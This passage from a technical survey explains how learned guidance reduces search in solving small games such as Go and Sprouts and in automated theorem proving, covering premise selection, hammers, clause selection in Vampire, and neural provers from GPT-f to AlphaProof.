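One position shows where the savings came from. Two White moves there both win, so a player could choose either. The fixed network gave the first a probability of 0.416 and the second 0.133, and the solver that used it searched 1.48 billion positions on the first move. With continued training, the solver soon switched to the second move and needed about 95 million positions there.

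These savings are substantial, but they have not been enough to solve the whole 7-by-7 game. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* left some openings unsolved after a day of search, and *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) reports only that many experts believe White wins.

### Games solved in 2025 and 2026

*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solved 23 small Go boards for the first time under the rule that no move may recreate an earlier board position. Eleven of them, including the 3-by-10 board, had not been solved under any rules. The paper's program, Sanko, took 16 minutes with six threads to prove that Black can win the whole 5-by-5 board. The previous solver (*Expected Work Search*, 2024), which combined estimates of winning chances and proof size, took 5.25 hours with six processes on a laptop.

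Sanko uses a very small learned guide that estimates the chance of winning from 14 features, such as the number of stones and the empty points next to them. It uses this estimate to set the initial proof numbers. The guide affects only the order of the search, so even a badly trained one could not produce a wrong result. The guide reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 compared with no guide, and by a factor of 3.2 compared with a handwritten one.

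A theorem about reusing results reduced the search far more. Under this repetition rule, whether a move is legal can depend on how the players reached the position, so a result from one line of play may be wrong in another. Kharma and Schintke proved that a winning strategy usually stays valid unless it requires the winner to create a board that has already occurred. Boards that the loser may not recreate don't invalidate the strategy, because they only reduce the loser's options. With this theorem, solving the 3-by-7 board took 112 million expansions instead of 664 billion, almost 6,000 times fewer.

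Solving Sprouts also relies on combining results. Players take turns drawing curves between spots, and the last player able to move wins. A position often splits into separate regions. A theorem from the 1930s reduces each region to a single number, and these numbers determine who wins the whole position. A solver can therefore analyse the regions one at a time instead of searching every way players could switch between them. Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, used this method on up to 1,024 processor cores and solved 42 new starting positions. All 42 results agree with a conjecture that the first player wins exactly when the number of starting spots leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by 6. Proving the conjecture would settle every starting position without further search.

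Some other recent solutions needed no such guidance because the games are small enough:

- *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) gives a look-up table for every position in Connect Four. The result from the starting position had been known since 1988.
- *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) does the same for a small version of the single-player game 2048.
- Young (2025), in *Collapsi is strongly solved*, found that the first player can force a win in 77.7% of deals in a new game that never lasts more than 14 moves.

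*The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) separates the work of finding a strategy from the work of checking it. In this game, each player tries to complete a square. A solver settled 179 million positions to find a win for the first player on the 5-by-5 board. The published strategy is much shorter, with two rules (complete a square if possible, otherwise block one) and a table of moves for other situations. A program formally proved correct then checks the strategy against every possible reply.

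### Boards of every size

For some games, a theorem rules out any fast method that works on boards of every size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that n-by-n chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson soon proved the same for checkers, and for Go under the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A problem is complete for the class if every other problem in it can quickly be translated into that one. A fast way to tell who wins from any position in n-by-n checkers could therefore be used to solve every problem in EXPTIME quickly.

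The time hierarchy theorem shows that this is impossible. Its proof uses the task of taking a program's text, n characters long, running the program on that text for 2ⁿ steps, and giving the opposite of its answer, or yes if it has not finished. This takes exponential time, and no program can do it in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n. If a program could, we could add blank comments to its text until 2ⁿ steps were more than it needed. The program would then give the wrong answer when run on that text, because the correct answer is the opposite of whatever it outputs.

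It follows that no polynomial-time program can play these games perfectly from every position on every board. This result depends on no unproved assumption, unlike the many hardness results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT refuted in October 2026. It applies to both neural networks and handwritten rules, but the proof covers only programs that make no random choices.

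The theorem concerns a single program for all board sizes, so it does not rule out a separate, reasonably small network for each size that plays perfectly. But if such networks exist, no polynomial-time training method could produce them, because training and playing together would then amount to the program that the theorem rules out. In Jones's Hex experiments, the training needed for perfect play also grew exponentially with board size, but that result is a measurement on small boards rather than a proof.

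As with chess, the theorem concerns only how the work grows with the size of the board, so it can't be used to judge how hard the ordinary 8-by-8 or 19-by-19 game is. A program that only prints "draw" instantly gives the right result for the starting position in checkers. The positions that make the general problem hard are also highly artificial. Mathematicians design them on enormous boards so that the pieces imitate the steps of a computer.

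Othello shows that a complexity result for n-by-n boards can be a misleading guide to the standard game. Solving 8-by-8 Othello took about 15,000 times as much forward search as solving checkers and came 16 years later, although the n-by-n results suggest that Othello is no harder and may be easier. Shigeki Iwata and Takumi Kasai proved in 1994 that n-by-n Othello is PSPACE-complete, like Sokoban, and nobody has proved that problems in that class require exponential time.

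Results on smaller boards suggest that a proof for 19-by-19 Go is out of reach. Kharma and Schintke found that the search grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to a board with at least two rows. They estimate that the 6-by-6 board would take 50 days or more on their 192-thread machine. The full board has 361 points, and if the trend continued, solving it would take more than 10¹¹⁰ times as much search as the 30-point boards they have solved. A general argument like the one for Hex could avoid that search, but nobody has found one that gives the value of the full board.

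## Choosing lemmas and clauses in automated provers

Libraries of formal mathematics hold hundreds of thousands of proved results, and a program proving a new theorem can use any of them. The right lemma may save an enormous search, just as one short argument in Hex replaces a search through every line of play. But every lemma is also another option at every step, so a larger library widens the search tree even as it shortens the best proof.

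### Why a whole library overwhelms a prover

Automated provers combine known statements to derive new ones. A set of 32 statements has 496 pairs to combine, while a set of 200,000, roughly the size of Lean's main library, Mathlib, has about 20 billion. Most pairs yield nothing because their parts don't match, but each success adds a new statement that may combine with all the others.

Premise selection means drawing up a shortlist of lemmas before the prover starts. If a proof needs five lemmas, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁴ ways to choose them from 200,000, but only 201,376 ways to choose them from a shortlist of 32. The shortlist therefore leaves about one in 10¹⁹ of the original combinations.

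A shortlist of lemmas saves search only if it contains a set sufficient for a proof. If a proof needs five lemmas and each has a 90% chance of making the list, independently of the others, all five make it only 59% of the time. When an essential lemma is missing, the prover usually runs until its time is up. It never looks outside its shortlist, whereas Levin tree search eventually returns to moves that its policy rated as unlikely. Many theorems have several proofs, however, so a list that misses one sufficient set may contain another.

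### How a hammer works

A hammer is a tool that fills small gaps in a formal proof automatically. The best known is Sledgehammer, for the proof assistant Isabelle. Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Magnushammer*, describe its steps:

1. It selects facts that resemble the goal, usually a few hundred.
2. It translates the goal and those facts into a simpler logic.
3. It runs several automatic provers on the translation.
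4. If one succeeds, it takes the facts used in that proof and rebuilds the proof with Isabelle's own methods.

Isabelle checks each proof itself, so a bug in an external prover cannot let a false theorem through. The external provers mainly help by narrowing a few hundred facts down to the handful needed for the proof.

### From shared symbols to learned embeddings

The oldest lemma selectors compare symbols. MePo, which Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson developed for Sledgehammer, starts with the symbols in the goal and picks facts that share enough of them, giving more weight to rare symbols. It then adds the symbols in those facts to the ones from the goal and repeats the selection.

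Shared symbols are an imperfect guide to useful premises. *TheoremGraph* (2026) notes that a theorem's proof may depend on a tool or a classification result whose statement looks nothing like the theorem. The nearest-neighbour method therefore finds earlier theorems that resemble the goal and suggests the premises used in their proofs. People must still decide which features make two theorems similar.

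In *DeepMath* (2016), Alemi, Chollet and colleagues replaced the handmade features with neural networks. They worked with the 57,917-theorem library of Mizar, another proof assistant. Hammers could prove about 40% of these theorems at the time, and the researchers estimated that perfect premise selection would raise this to at least 56%. Their network turns the goal and a candidate premise into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and uses them to estimate whether the premise will help. The automatic prover E then tried the 16 best premises, the best 32, and so on up to 1,024.

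| Longest list tried | Proved with nearest neighbours | Proved with the best neural selector |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| 256 | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 67.9% |

The test used only theorems that some automatic prover had already proved, so the percentages do not apply to the whole library. The neural selector's lead was largest on the shortest premise lists, where order matters most. The two kinds of selector also found different proofs, and one neural model and the nearest-neighbour method together proved 74% of the test theorems.

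Magnushammer ranks premises in two stages. A typical goal in Isabelle has 30,000 to 50,000 premises available. The program computes their embeddings in advance, so the first stage runs the network only once per goal, then picks the 1,024 premises whose embeddings are closest to the goal's. In the second stage, the network reads the goal together with each of these premises and ranks them again. This is more accurate but much slower, because the network runs once for every pair.

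Magnushammer skips the translation and the external provers. It passes the top premises directly to Isabelle's tactics, which are commands that transform or prove a goal. It tries 36 tactics with 14 different numbers of premises, making about 500 attempts per theorem, each limited to two seconds. It proved 59.5% of 1,000 Isabelle theorems, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. The two systems use computing power so differently that an exactly equal budget is hard to define, but Magnushammer proved more theorems over a wide range of budgets.

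Most of the gain came from the embeddings. In a smaller version of the system, the embedding stage alone proved 54.2% of the theorems, and adding the second ranking raised this to 56.3%. Training on about 4,000 examples, 0.1% of the data, was enough to beat Sledgehammer.

### LeanHammer

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. Its selector, LeanPremise, was trained on 206,005 proofs. For each goal in a proof, the researchers recorded every premise used to prove the theorem, including those Lean's automation used without the proof's author naming them. This gave 5.8 million goal-premise pairs, with the premises drawn from a library of 265,348. Training moved each goal's embedding towards those of its premises and away from those of other premises. The largest version has 82 million weights and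 took 6.5 days to train on one graphics processor.

One example in the paper is the theorem that y equals the greatest common divisor of x and y, up to an invertible factor such as −1, exactly when y divides x. LeanPremise listed 32 premises. LeanHammer gave the top 16 to an external prover, Zipperposition, and kept all 32 to try as direct steps in Lean. It split the theorem into its two directions. Zipperposition proved one direction using two of its 16 premises but could not prove the other. For that direction, LeanHammer applied premise 18, that two elements that divide each other are equal up to an invertible factor, which left two easy goals. LeanHammer would have missed this proof if it had kept only the top 16 premises.

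The researchers tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems held out of training. Recall is the share of the human proof's premises that the selector ranks in its top 32. ReProver is an earlier neural selector, trained to find premises for the next tactic only. In the last column, a theorem counts as proved if any of four configurations of the hammer succeeds.

| Source of premises | Recall | Proved, standard configuration | Proved, any configuration |
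|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| The human proof | 100% | 41.0% | 43.0% |

LeanPremise's recall was 73% higher than MePo's, but it led to only 21% more proofs. One reason is that recall is an average over premises, while a proof needs all of its premises. If each premise independently has a 73% chance of being selected, all five premises for a proof will be selected only about 20% of the time.

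Irrelevant premises also hurt performance. In the standard configuration, the hammer did worse with ReProver's premises than with none. Extra premises give the prover more to search through, and a single premise can make translation fail if it uses features of Lean's logic that the translator cannot handle. When the external prover ran alone, translation failed on 21.7% of theorems with human-chosen premises and on 26.7% with LeanPremise's.

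In the bottom row, the hammer failed on 57% of the theorems even with the human's premises, so much of the problem lies beyond premise selection. With the external prover alone, the most common failure, on 43.6% of all theorems, was that the program could translate the theorem but not prove it. Some of these theorems needed induction or arithmetic, which these provers handle badly. Almost all the theorems LeanHammer did prove have human proofs of only one or two lines.

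Zhu and colleagues treat the human's premises as the best case, but a selector can occasionally do better by finding premises for a different proof. On 33 theorems from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, with premises used only as direct steps, the hammer proved 13 (39.4%) with LeanPremise and 10 (30.3%) with the human's premises, a difference of only three theorems.

Handwritten selection remains useful as a second opinion. LeanPremise and MePo together proved 37.6% of the Mathlib theorems, compared with 33.3% for LeanPremise alone.

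### Selectors that use the dependency graph

A library also records which results depend on which others, and two later selectors tried to use this. In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025) used a second network to adjust ReProver's embedding of each result according to the other results it refers to. The share of correct premises among the top ten rose from 39.6% to 50.3%.

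However, the score did not fall when Petrovčič and colleagues removed parts of the graph. A single network found 48.5% of the premises with the full graph and 50.0% without the links between goals and premises. They concluded that the improvement may have come from a different training objective and from comparing each correct premise with the whole library instead of a sample. They measured only retrieval, so nobody knows how many extra proofs the improvement would give.

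In a much larger effort, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built DAPS, which represents each premise by its text and a sample of its neighbours in the dependency graph. Its training treats all the premises of a proof as a group. On theorems from files kept out of training, DAPS placed 78.7% of the correct premises in its top 16, compared with 67.3% for LeanHammer's selector trained on the same data. On competition-style problems the figures were 13.8% and 2.0%, so both selectors did poorly outside the kind of mathematics they were trained on.

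The training objective also mattered a great deal. Training DAPS on one premise at a time reduced its recall in the top 32 on the held-out files from 89.3% to 56.0%. A comparison between two selectors is therefore weak evidence about the graph's value unless both were trained in the same way, though this drop doesn't show that the graph is useless.

Chen and colleagues also gave the selected premises to two language models that write whole Lean proofs. They tested the models on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, with four attempts per problem.

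| Premises supplied | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| From LeanHammer's selector | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| From DAPS | 54.0% | 49.1% |

The selector with much better recall helped one model and made no real difference to the other. Both models had already memorised many common lemmas, and nobody had trained them to use a supplied list. Adding premises from DAPS raised DeepSeek's single-attempt success rate from 34.1% to 38.1%, but allowing a second attempt without any premises raised it more, to 42.2%.

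### Choosing the next clause

Once an automatic prover has its premises, it has to choose how to combine them. The strongest provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, look for a proof by contradiction. They negate the goal and turn it and the premises into clauses, which are statements that at least one of several things is true. To prove that 12 is even, for example, a prover might start with the rule "n is not divisible by 4, or n is even", the fact "12 is divisible by 4" and the negated goal "12 is not even". The rule and the fact together give "12 is even", which contradicts the negated goal.

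In saturation, the prover keeps a set of active clauses and a waiting list. It repeatedly moves one clause from the list to the active set, combines it with every active clause in all permitted ways, and adds the results to the list. It stops when it derives a contradiction. It never has to backtrack, because everything it derives follows from the starting clauses and remains available. A wrong choice still wastes time, and it slows later steps because each new clause has to be checked against a larger active set. The number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses activated.

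Provers traditionally alternate between the oldest clause on the list and the one with the fewest symbols. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, notes that a perfect heuristic would choose only clauses that end up in the proof, and that computing it must be intractable because it would essentially eliminate the search. Even a perfect guide would have to produce the whole proof, and in first-order logic no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. (Solvers for propositional logic, where every statement is simply true or false, do not face this problem.)

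*ENIGMA* (2017), built into the prover E, revived learned clause selection. It learned from earlier proof searches, treating clauses used in a proof as good examples and the others as bad ones. The first version used a simple linear formula so it could score millions of clauses quickly. *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021) describes later versions that used decision trees and graph neural networks.

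### Paying for guidance

Speed matters much more here than in Lean, where a hammer selects premises once per goal and can spend a second on it. A saturation prover may generate thousands of clauses per second and has to score each one. According to *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), a prover could make hundreds or thousands of inferences in the time its network took to evaluate one clause on an ordinary processor. If scoring a clause takes as long as a thousand inferences, the network must eliminate about 99.9% of the search just to match the unguided prover's time.

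A search guided by the network alone often processed only 1% as many clauses as an unguided one. The solution was to use the network for the first half of the search time and then switch to fast heuristics, which had a better starting point because of the network's good early choices.

Guides that needed less computation made it possible to use a network throughout the proof search. In *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer*, Suda (2021) scored each clause only by how the prover had derived it, without using its content. His 2025 system uses the content, but runs its most computationally demanding network only once, on the starting clauses. Small networks then compute each new clause's score from existing results for its parts and the clauses it came from.

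Guided Vampire spends about a third of its computation on the networks, so the guidance has to reduce the rest of the prover's work by more than a third to be worthwhile. On problems that both the guided and unguided versions solved, the guided version activated 5.5 times fewer clauses on average, which means roughly 30 times fewer pairs of active clauses. It needed more activations than the unguided version on only 7% of these problems.

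On new problems, with a time limit of about ten seconds, the guided prover solved 20% more. This gain is much smaller than the saving in clauses because many of the remaining problems need far more than 5.5 times the available search. Still, in a longer experiment, the guided prover solved 49 problems from a standard collection that no system had been recorded as solving.

### Vampire on four collections

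Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) tested the same approach more widely in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*. They limited both versions of Vampire to 32 billion processor instructions per problem, or about 12 seconds, including the network's instructions. TPTP is a general collection of problems for automatic provers, and the other three collections come from the libraries of proof assistants.

| Collection | Problems | Solved by default | Solved with learned guidance | Gain |
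|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training problems) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 28% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93% |

The Mizar problems include only the premises that the human proof needed, which makes premise selection perfect by that standard. The guide still doubled the number solved, so choosing lemmas and choosing clauses are largely separate problems. Chvalovský and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation, ENIGMA and related methods proved about 75% of the Mizar theorems when given the human proof's premises and about 60% when they had to select their own.

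In another experiment, the researchers removed some of Vampire's built-in restrictions on how clauses may combine. These restrictions prune the search and are proven never to make a provable theorem unprovable. Without them, the share of TPTP problems solved fell from 55.3% to 40.4%. Learned guidance then raised it to 61.3%, which is more than the unguided prover solved with the restrictions in place. Guidance and the restrictions together solved 70.3%, so the network did not fully replace the restrictions.

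The networks were surprisingly specialised, and one trained on a single collection usually made Vampire perform worse than its default on the others. The main exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. The researchers suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with how each collection translates its theorems into clauses. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days did almost as well as the four specialised ones, and slightly better on Isabelle.

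The gain was also smaller against a stronger baseline. In practice, people run Vampire with a schedule of many different settings, since a problem that one setting can't solve may be easy for another. Twenty days of automated searching produced 569 unguided settings that together solved 12,720 TPTP problems. Adding 244 guided settings raised the total to 13,247, an increase of only 4.1%. At the usual limit of about 12 seconds per problem, however, the combined schedule solved 12.2% more than the unguided one. Most of the problems solved with the network's guidance could also be solved without it, given enough time and enough different settings.

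## Neural proof search from GPT-f to AlphaProof

The guides in LeanHammer and Vampire choose from a list, either of library lemmas or of clauses the prover has already derived. Many proofs also need something that is on no list. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) gives an example from Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. One way to prove 3 + 2 = 5 is to show that 3 + 2 = B and B = 5 for some B. The goal does not determine B, which could be any expression. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1. A language model can propose 4 + 1 because it writes each step as text.

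### How proof differs from Go

AlphaZero's method seems to suit proof well, with tactics in place of moves and Lean enforcing the rules, but a prover cannot list all the possible tactics and has to sample a few from a language model. A Go program can give every legal move a probability, so a long enough search eventually tries them all. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, point out that if all of a prover's samples fail, it has no guidance on what to try next.

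A tactic may also create several goals, and the proof has to close every one, whereas AlphaZero can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. Mistakes are harder to notice in proof search, too. A weak move in Go rarely loses at once, but a legal tactic can leave a goal that is impossible to prove, and the program may use much of its search budget trying to prove it.

In self-play, a Go program always faces an opponent of its own strength, so its training games get harder as it improves. A prover has no opponent, and the difficulty of a theorem is fixed. If every theorem is too hard, the prover has no finished proofs to learn from, and it learns very little from theorems it always proves. It therefore needs a large supply of statements at every level of difficulty in between.

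### One short proof

Lample and colleagues use the theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k, for whole numbers from zero up. Their Lean proof has four tactics:

1. `induction k` replaces the goal with two others. One is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The other is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an extra assumption.
2. `exact h₀` closes the first goal with the original assumption, n ≤ m.
3. `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` removes the "+ 1" from both sides of the second goal.
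4. `exact k_ih` closes that goal with the extra assumption.

Suppose a program samples three tactics for the original goal. The first tries to close the goal with n ≤ m, which Lean rejects because the statements do not match. The second starts an induction on n, after which the program must prove n + 1 + k ≤ m + k, and the extra assumption, n + k ≤ m + k, is too weak to help. The third is the induction on k. Lean accepts both inductions, so the program needs a value function to estimate which is more promising.

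After the induction on k, the program can search for proofs of the two goals separately. If it kept them together, it would repeat the search for the second goal for each way of working on the first. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a theorem about multiplication that splits into four goals, which would cause even more repetition. The goals can be separated only if they share no unknowns. In the Metamath example, a program that postponed choosing B could not treat 3 + 2 = B and B = 5 as independent.

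The number of steps depends on how much each tactic does. Lean's `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers, can prove this whole theorem in one step.

### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

Polu and Sutskever's program, GPT-f, used a language model with 774 million weights. At each step, it expanded the goal whose path of tactics had the highest probability and sampled 32 tactics for it. This is Levin tree search without the correction for depth. GPT-f proved 56.2% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, while the best earlier system had proved 21.2%. Each search made at most 128 expansions, but generating the tactics took so much computation that an evaluation on about 1,000 theorems used around 1,000 GPU-hours.

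HyperTree Proof Search used a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's and kept training its policy and value function on the results of its own searches. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 41.0% of the miniF2F competition problems, compared with 36.6% for a later version of GPT-f.

Lample and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's way of learning from search transferred poorly to theorem proving. A policy trained on the tactics that the search had favoured proved 37.5% of a set of algebraic and trigonometric identities, compared with 78.1% for a policy trained only on the shortest proofs of goals that the search had solved. The difference was smaller in Metamath. A search may favour a tactic for a long time without finishing a proof, so the tactics it favours are a less reliable guide than completed proofs.

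### AlphaProof's search

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied these ideas on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three billion weights. The network reads the current goals and assumptions, writes six candidate tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. The program runs the tactics in Lean, discards those that fail, and merges those that lead to the same position.

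AlphaProof uses a formula much like AlphaGo's to choose which branch to follow. It converts the estimated number of remaining steps into a score, which is 0.98 for three steps and 0.61 for fifty. When a tactic creates several goals, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. In the induction proof, one goal needs one more tactic and the other needs two, so the theorem counts as three steps deep, although the whole proof has four tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this measure to steer the program toward splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

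When several goals are open, the search favours the one that looks hardest. The proof needs all of them, so work on the easy goals is wasted if the hardest can't be proved.

Six tactics are a tiny sample of an unlimited set. AlphaProof can sample more at positions it visits often, but with Hubert and colleagues' settings, a position needs about 2,150 visits to get a second batch. In a search of 4,000 simulations, few positions beyond the start of the tree can reach that number. Suppose a proof has ten steps and only one tactic works at each. If the policy gives that tactic a probability of 0.5 at every step, six samples per step will include it at all ten steps 85% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, this happens about once in 2,000 attempts. Real theorems often have several proofs, and separate attempts draw new samples, but more search within one tree does little to correct a poor policy.

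### Eighty million problems

The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib. To supply enough problems for reinforcement learning, the researchers had a version of Google's Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. They collected about 80 million translations in total.

Many translations changed the meaning of the problem. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first answer was correct 60% of the time. A mistranslation can still be useful for training because it is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof attempted a disproof about half the time.

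A scheduler chose AlphaProof's problems, filling the role that the opponent has in self-play. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not others. Each problem started with 250 simulations and received more after failures, up to 16,000.

Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks), and reinforcement learning took another 80,000. As in Go, this training reduced the search needed later. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far more simulations.

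### Training on one hard problem

AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning on problems that search alone did not solve. Gemini wrote variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and similar problems with different assumptions. It then generated more variants from the most promising ones, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for a single target. AlphaProof then trained on these variants while it continued to attempt the original problem.

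The variants give the program easier problems that are similar to the target. If it proves a special case, training makes the tactics it used more likely in the next attempt, so it may sample a step that the original policy would almost never have generated.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

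| Average computation per problem | Method | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, raised the share of problems solved in each set by about 11 percentage points, or a little over four points per tenfold increase. From there to 500 TPU-days, test-time training added about five points per tenfold increase, so the improvement stayed steady but took a great deal of compute. The table does not show how well tree search alone would have done with 50 TPU-days.

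Extra search helped most where the policy was already fairly good. As search time increased from two minutes to 12 hours, the solve rate on past IMO problems rose from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. Even 500 TPU-days of test-time training raised the combinatorics rate to only 20.3%.

### The 2024 olympiad

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then searched for up to ten minutes for a refutation of each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

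AlphaProof solved those three problems, each after two to three days of test-time training, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. One of the three was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the combined score as 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

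### Fewer steps, bigger tactics

AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO has only two tactics. The problem concerns four positive numbers, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

The first tactic applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, with hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. `nlinarith` then searches for a combination of the known facts that proves the result. The network had to be highly selective in choosing the inequality and the hints, but part of the search happened inside `nlinarith` and isn't included in a count of tree nodes.

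*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in an open system modelled on AlphaProof. It compares the system's 1.7-billion-weight network, Reaper-1, before and after reinforcement learning, using 151 problems that the network could solve at both stages.

| Average or median per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the proof | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Nodes in the search tree | 2,368 | 119 |
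| Characters in a tactic (median) | 19 | 66 |
| Time for Lean to run a tactic (median) | 12 ms | 43 ms |

The search tree shrank twentyfold, but each tactic took about three and a half times as long to write and run, so total search time probably fell by closer to sixfold.

If we treat these averages as one typical search, the effective branching factor rose from about 1.4 before training (the 21.7th root of 2,368) to 2.5 afterwards (the 5.2th root of 119). By this rough calculation, the tree shrank only because the proofs got shorter, and the search became broader at each step. The training target encourages shorter proofs because it counts every tactic as one step, however much work the tactic contains. Wang and colleagues suggest that future training should also take account of running time and length.

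Reaper-1 relied mainly on its policy to guide the search. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 188 of the 244 miniF2F problems using 512 simulations per attempt and 195 using 8,192. It still solved 193 with the value function switched off. In AlphaGo, by contrast, removing the value network lowered its rating by almost 500 Elo points.

Tree search can now be useful without AlphaProof's resources. Reaper-1's reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days. *NanoProof* (2026), another open system, solved 50.8% of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

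### Writing the whole proof at once

A whole-proof prover writes a complete Lean proof before Lean checks any of it. It gets no feedback on which goals remain after each tactic, so it has to track them itself. If the proof fails, the simplest response is to sample another.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2025) compared this method with tree search, using the same seven-billion-parameter model for both. In the tree search, Lean checks each proof up to the first error, and the program adds the valid steps to a tree. It then chooses a position in the tree, gives the model the remaining goals and has it write the rest of the proof. Finished proofs are too rare to guide the search, so the program also assigns a reward for reaching new positions.

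| Test set | Samples per problem | Independent whole proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (competition) | 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| miniF2F | 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate) | 3,200 | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| ProofNet | 25,600 | 23.7% | 25.3% |

The tree search made no clear difference with 3,200 samples and helped slightly with many more samples. Its lead of 2.5 points on miniF2F amounts to six problems. Without the reward for new positions, that lead fell to less than one point. Both methods used the same number of samples but not exactly the same amount of computation, because a sample that continues an existing proof contains only the remainder.

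Tree search probably added so little because the model had already learned to plan several steps ahead. *Lean-STaR* (2024), whose model writes an informal thought before each tactic, also replaced best-first tree search with independent sequences of steps.

Whole-proof provers improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. Some of them, such as Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, mix explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. Wang and colleagues list results on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

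| Prover | Weights | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | Whole proof | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proof | 84.6% |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | Tree search | 79.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proof | 76.6% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 7 billion | Tree search | 63.8% |

Reaper-1 did better than the whole-proof model of the same size, but one of its attempts could include 8,192 simulations, while a whole-proof attempt is a single piece of text. The table is therefore better evidence that both methods can work than that one is more efficient than the other.

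### Search inside written reasoning

Progress on harder problems was even faster. According to *h1* (2026), Logical Intelligence announced in January 2026 that its system Aleph had solved PutnamBench, the collection from which AlphaProof's Putnam test came. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had solved all 672 problems by September. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that same month, with excerpts from its model's reasoning.

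Many recent systems are agents built on general language models that reason at length before and between attempts. *AutoformBench* (2026), for example, instructs its agent to edit a Lean file, look up lemmas, write its own where the library has none, and keep compiling the result until it succeeds. If the agent gives up before using 10% of its budget, it gets a message to keep working.

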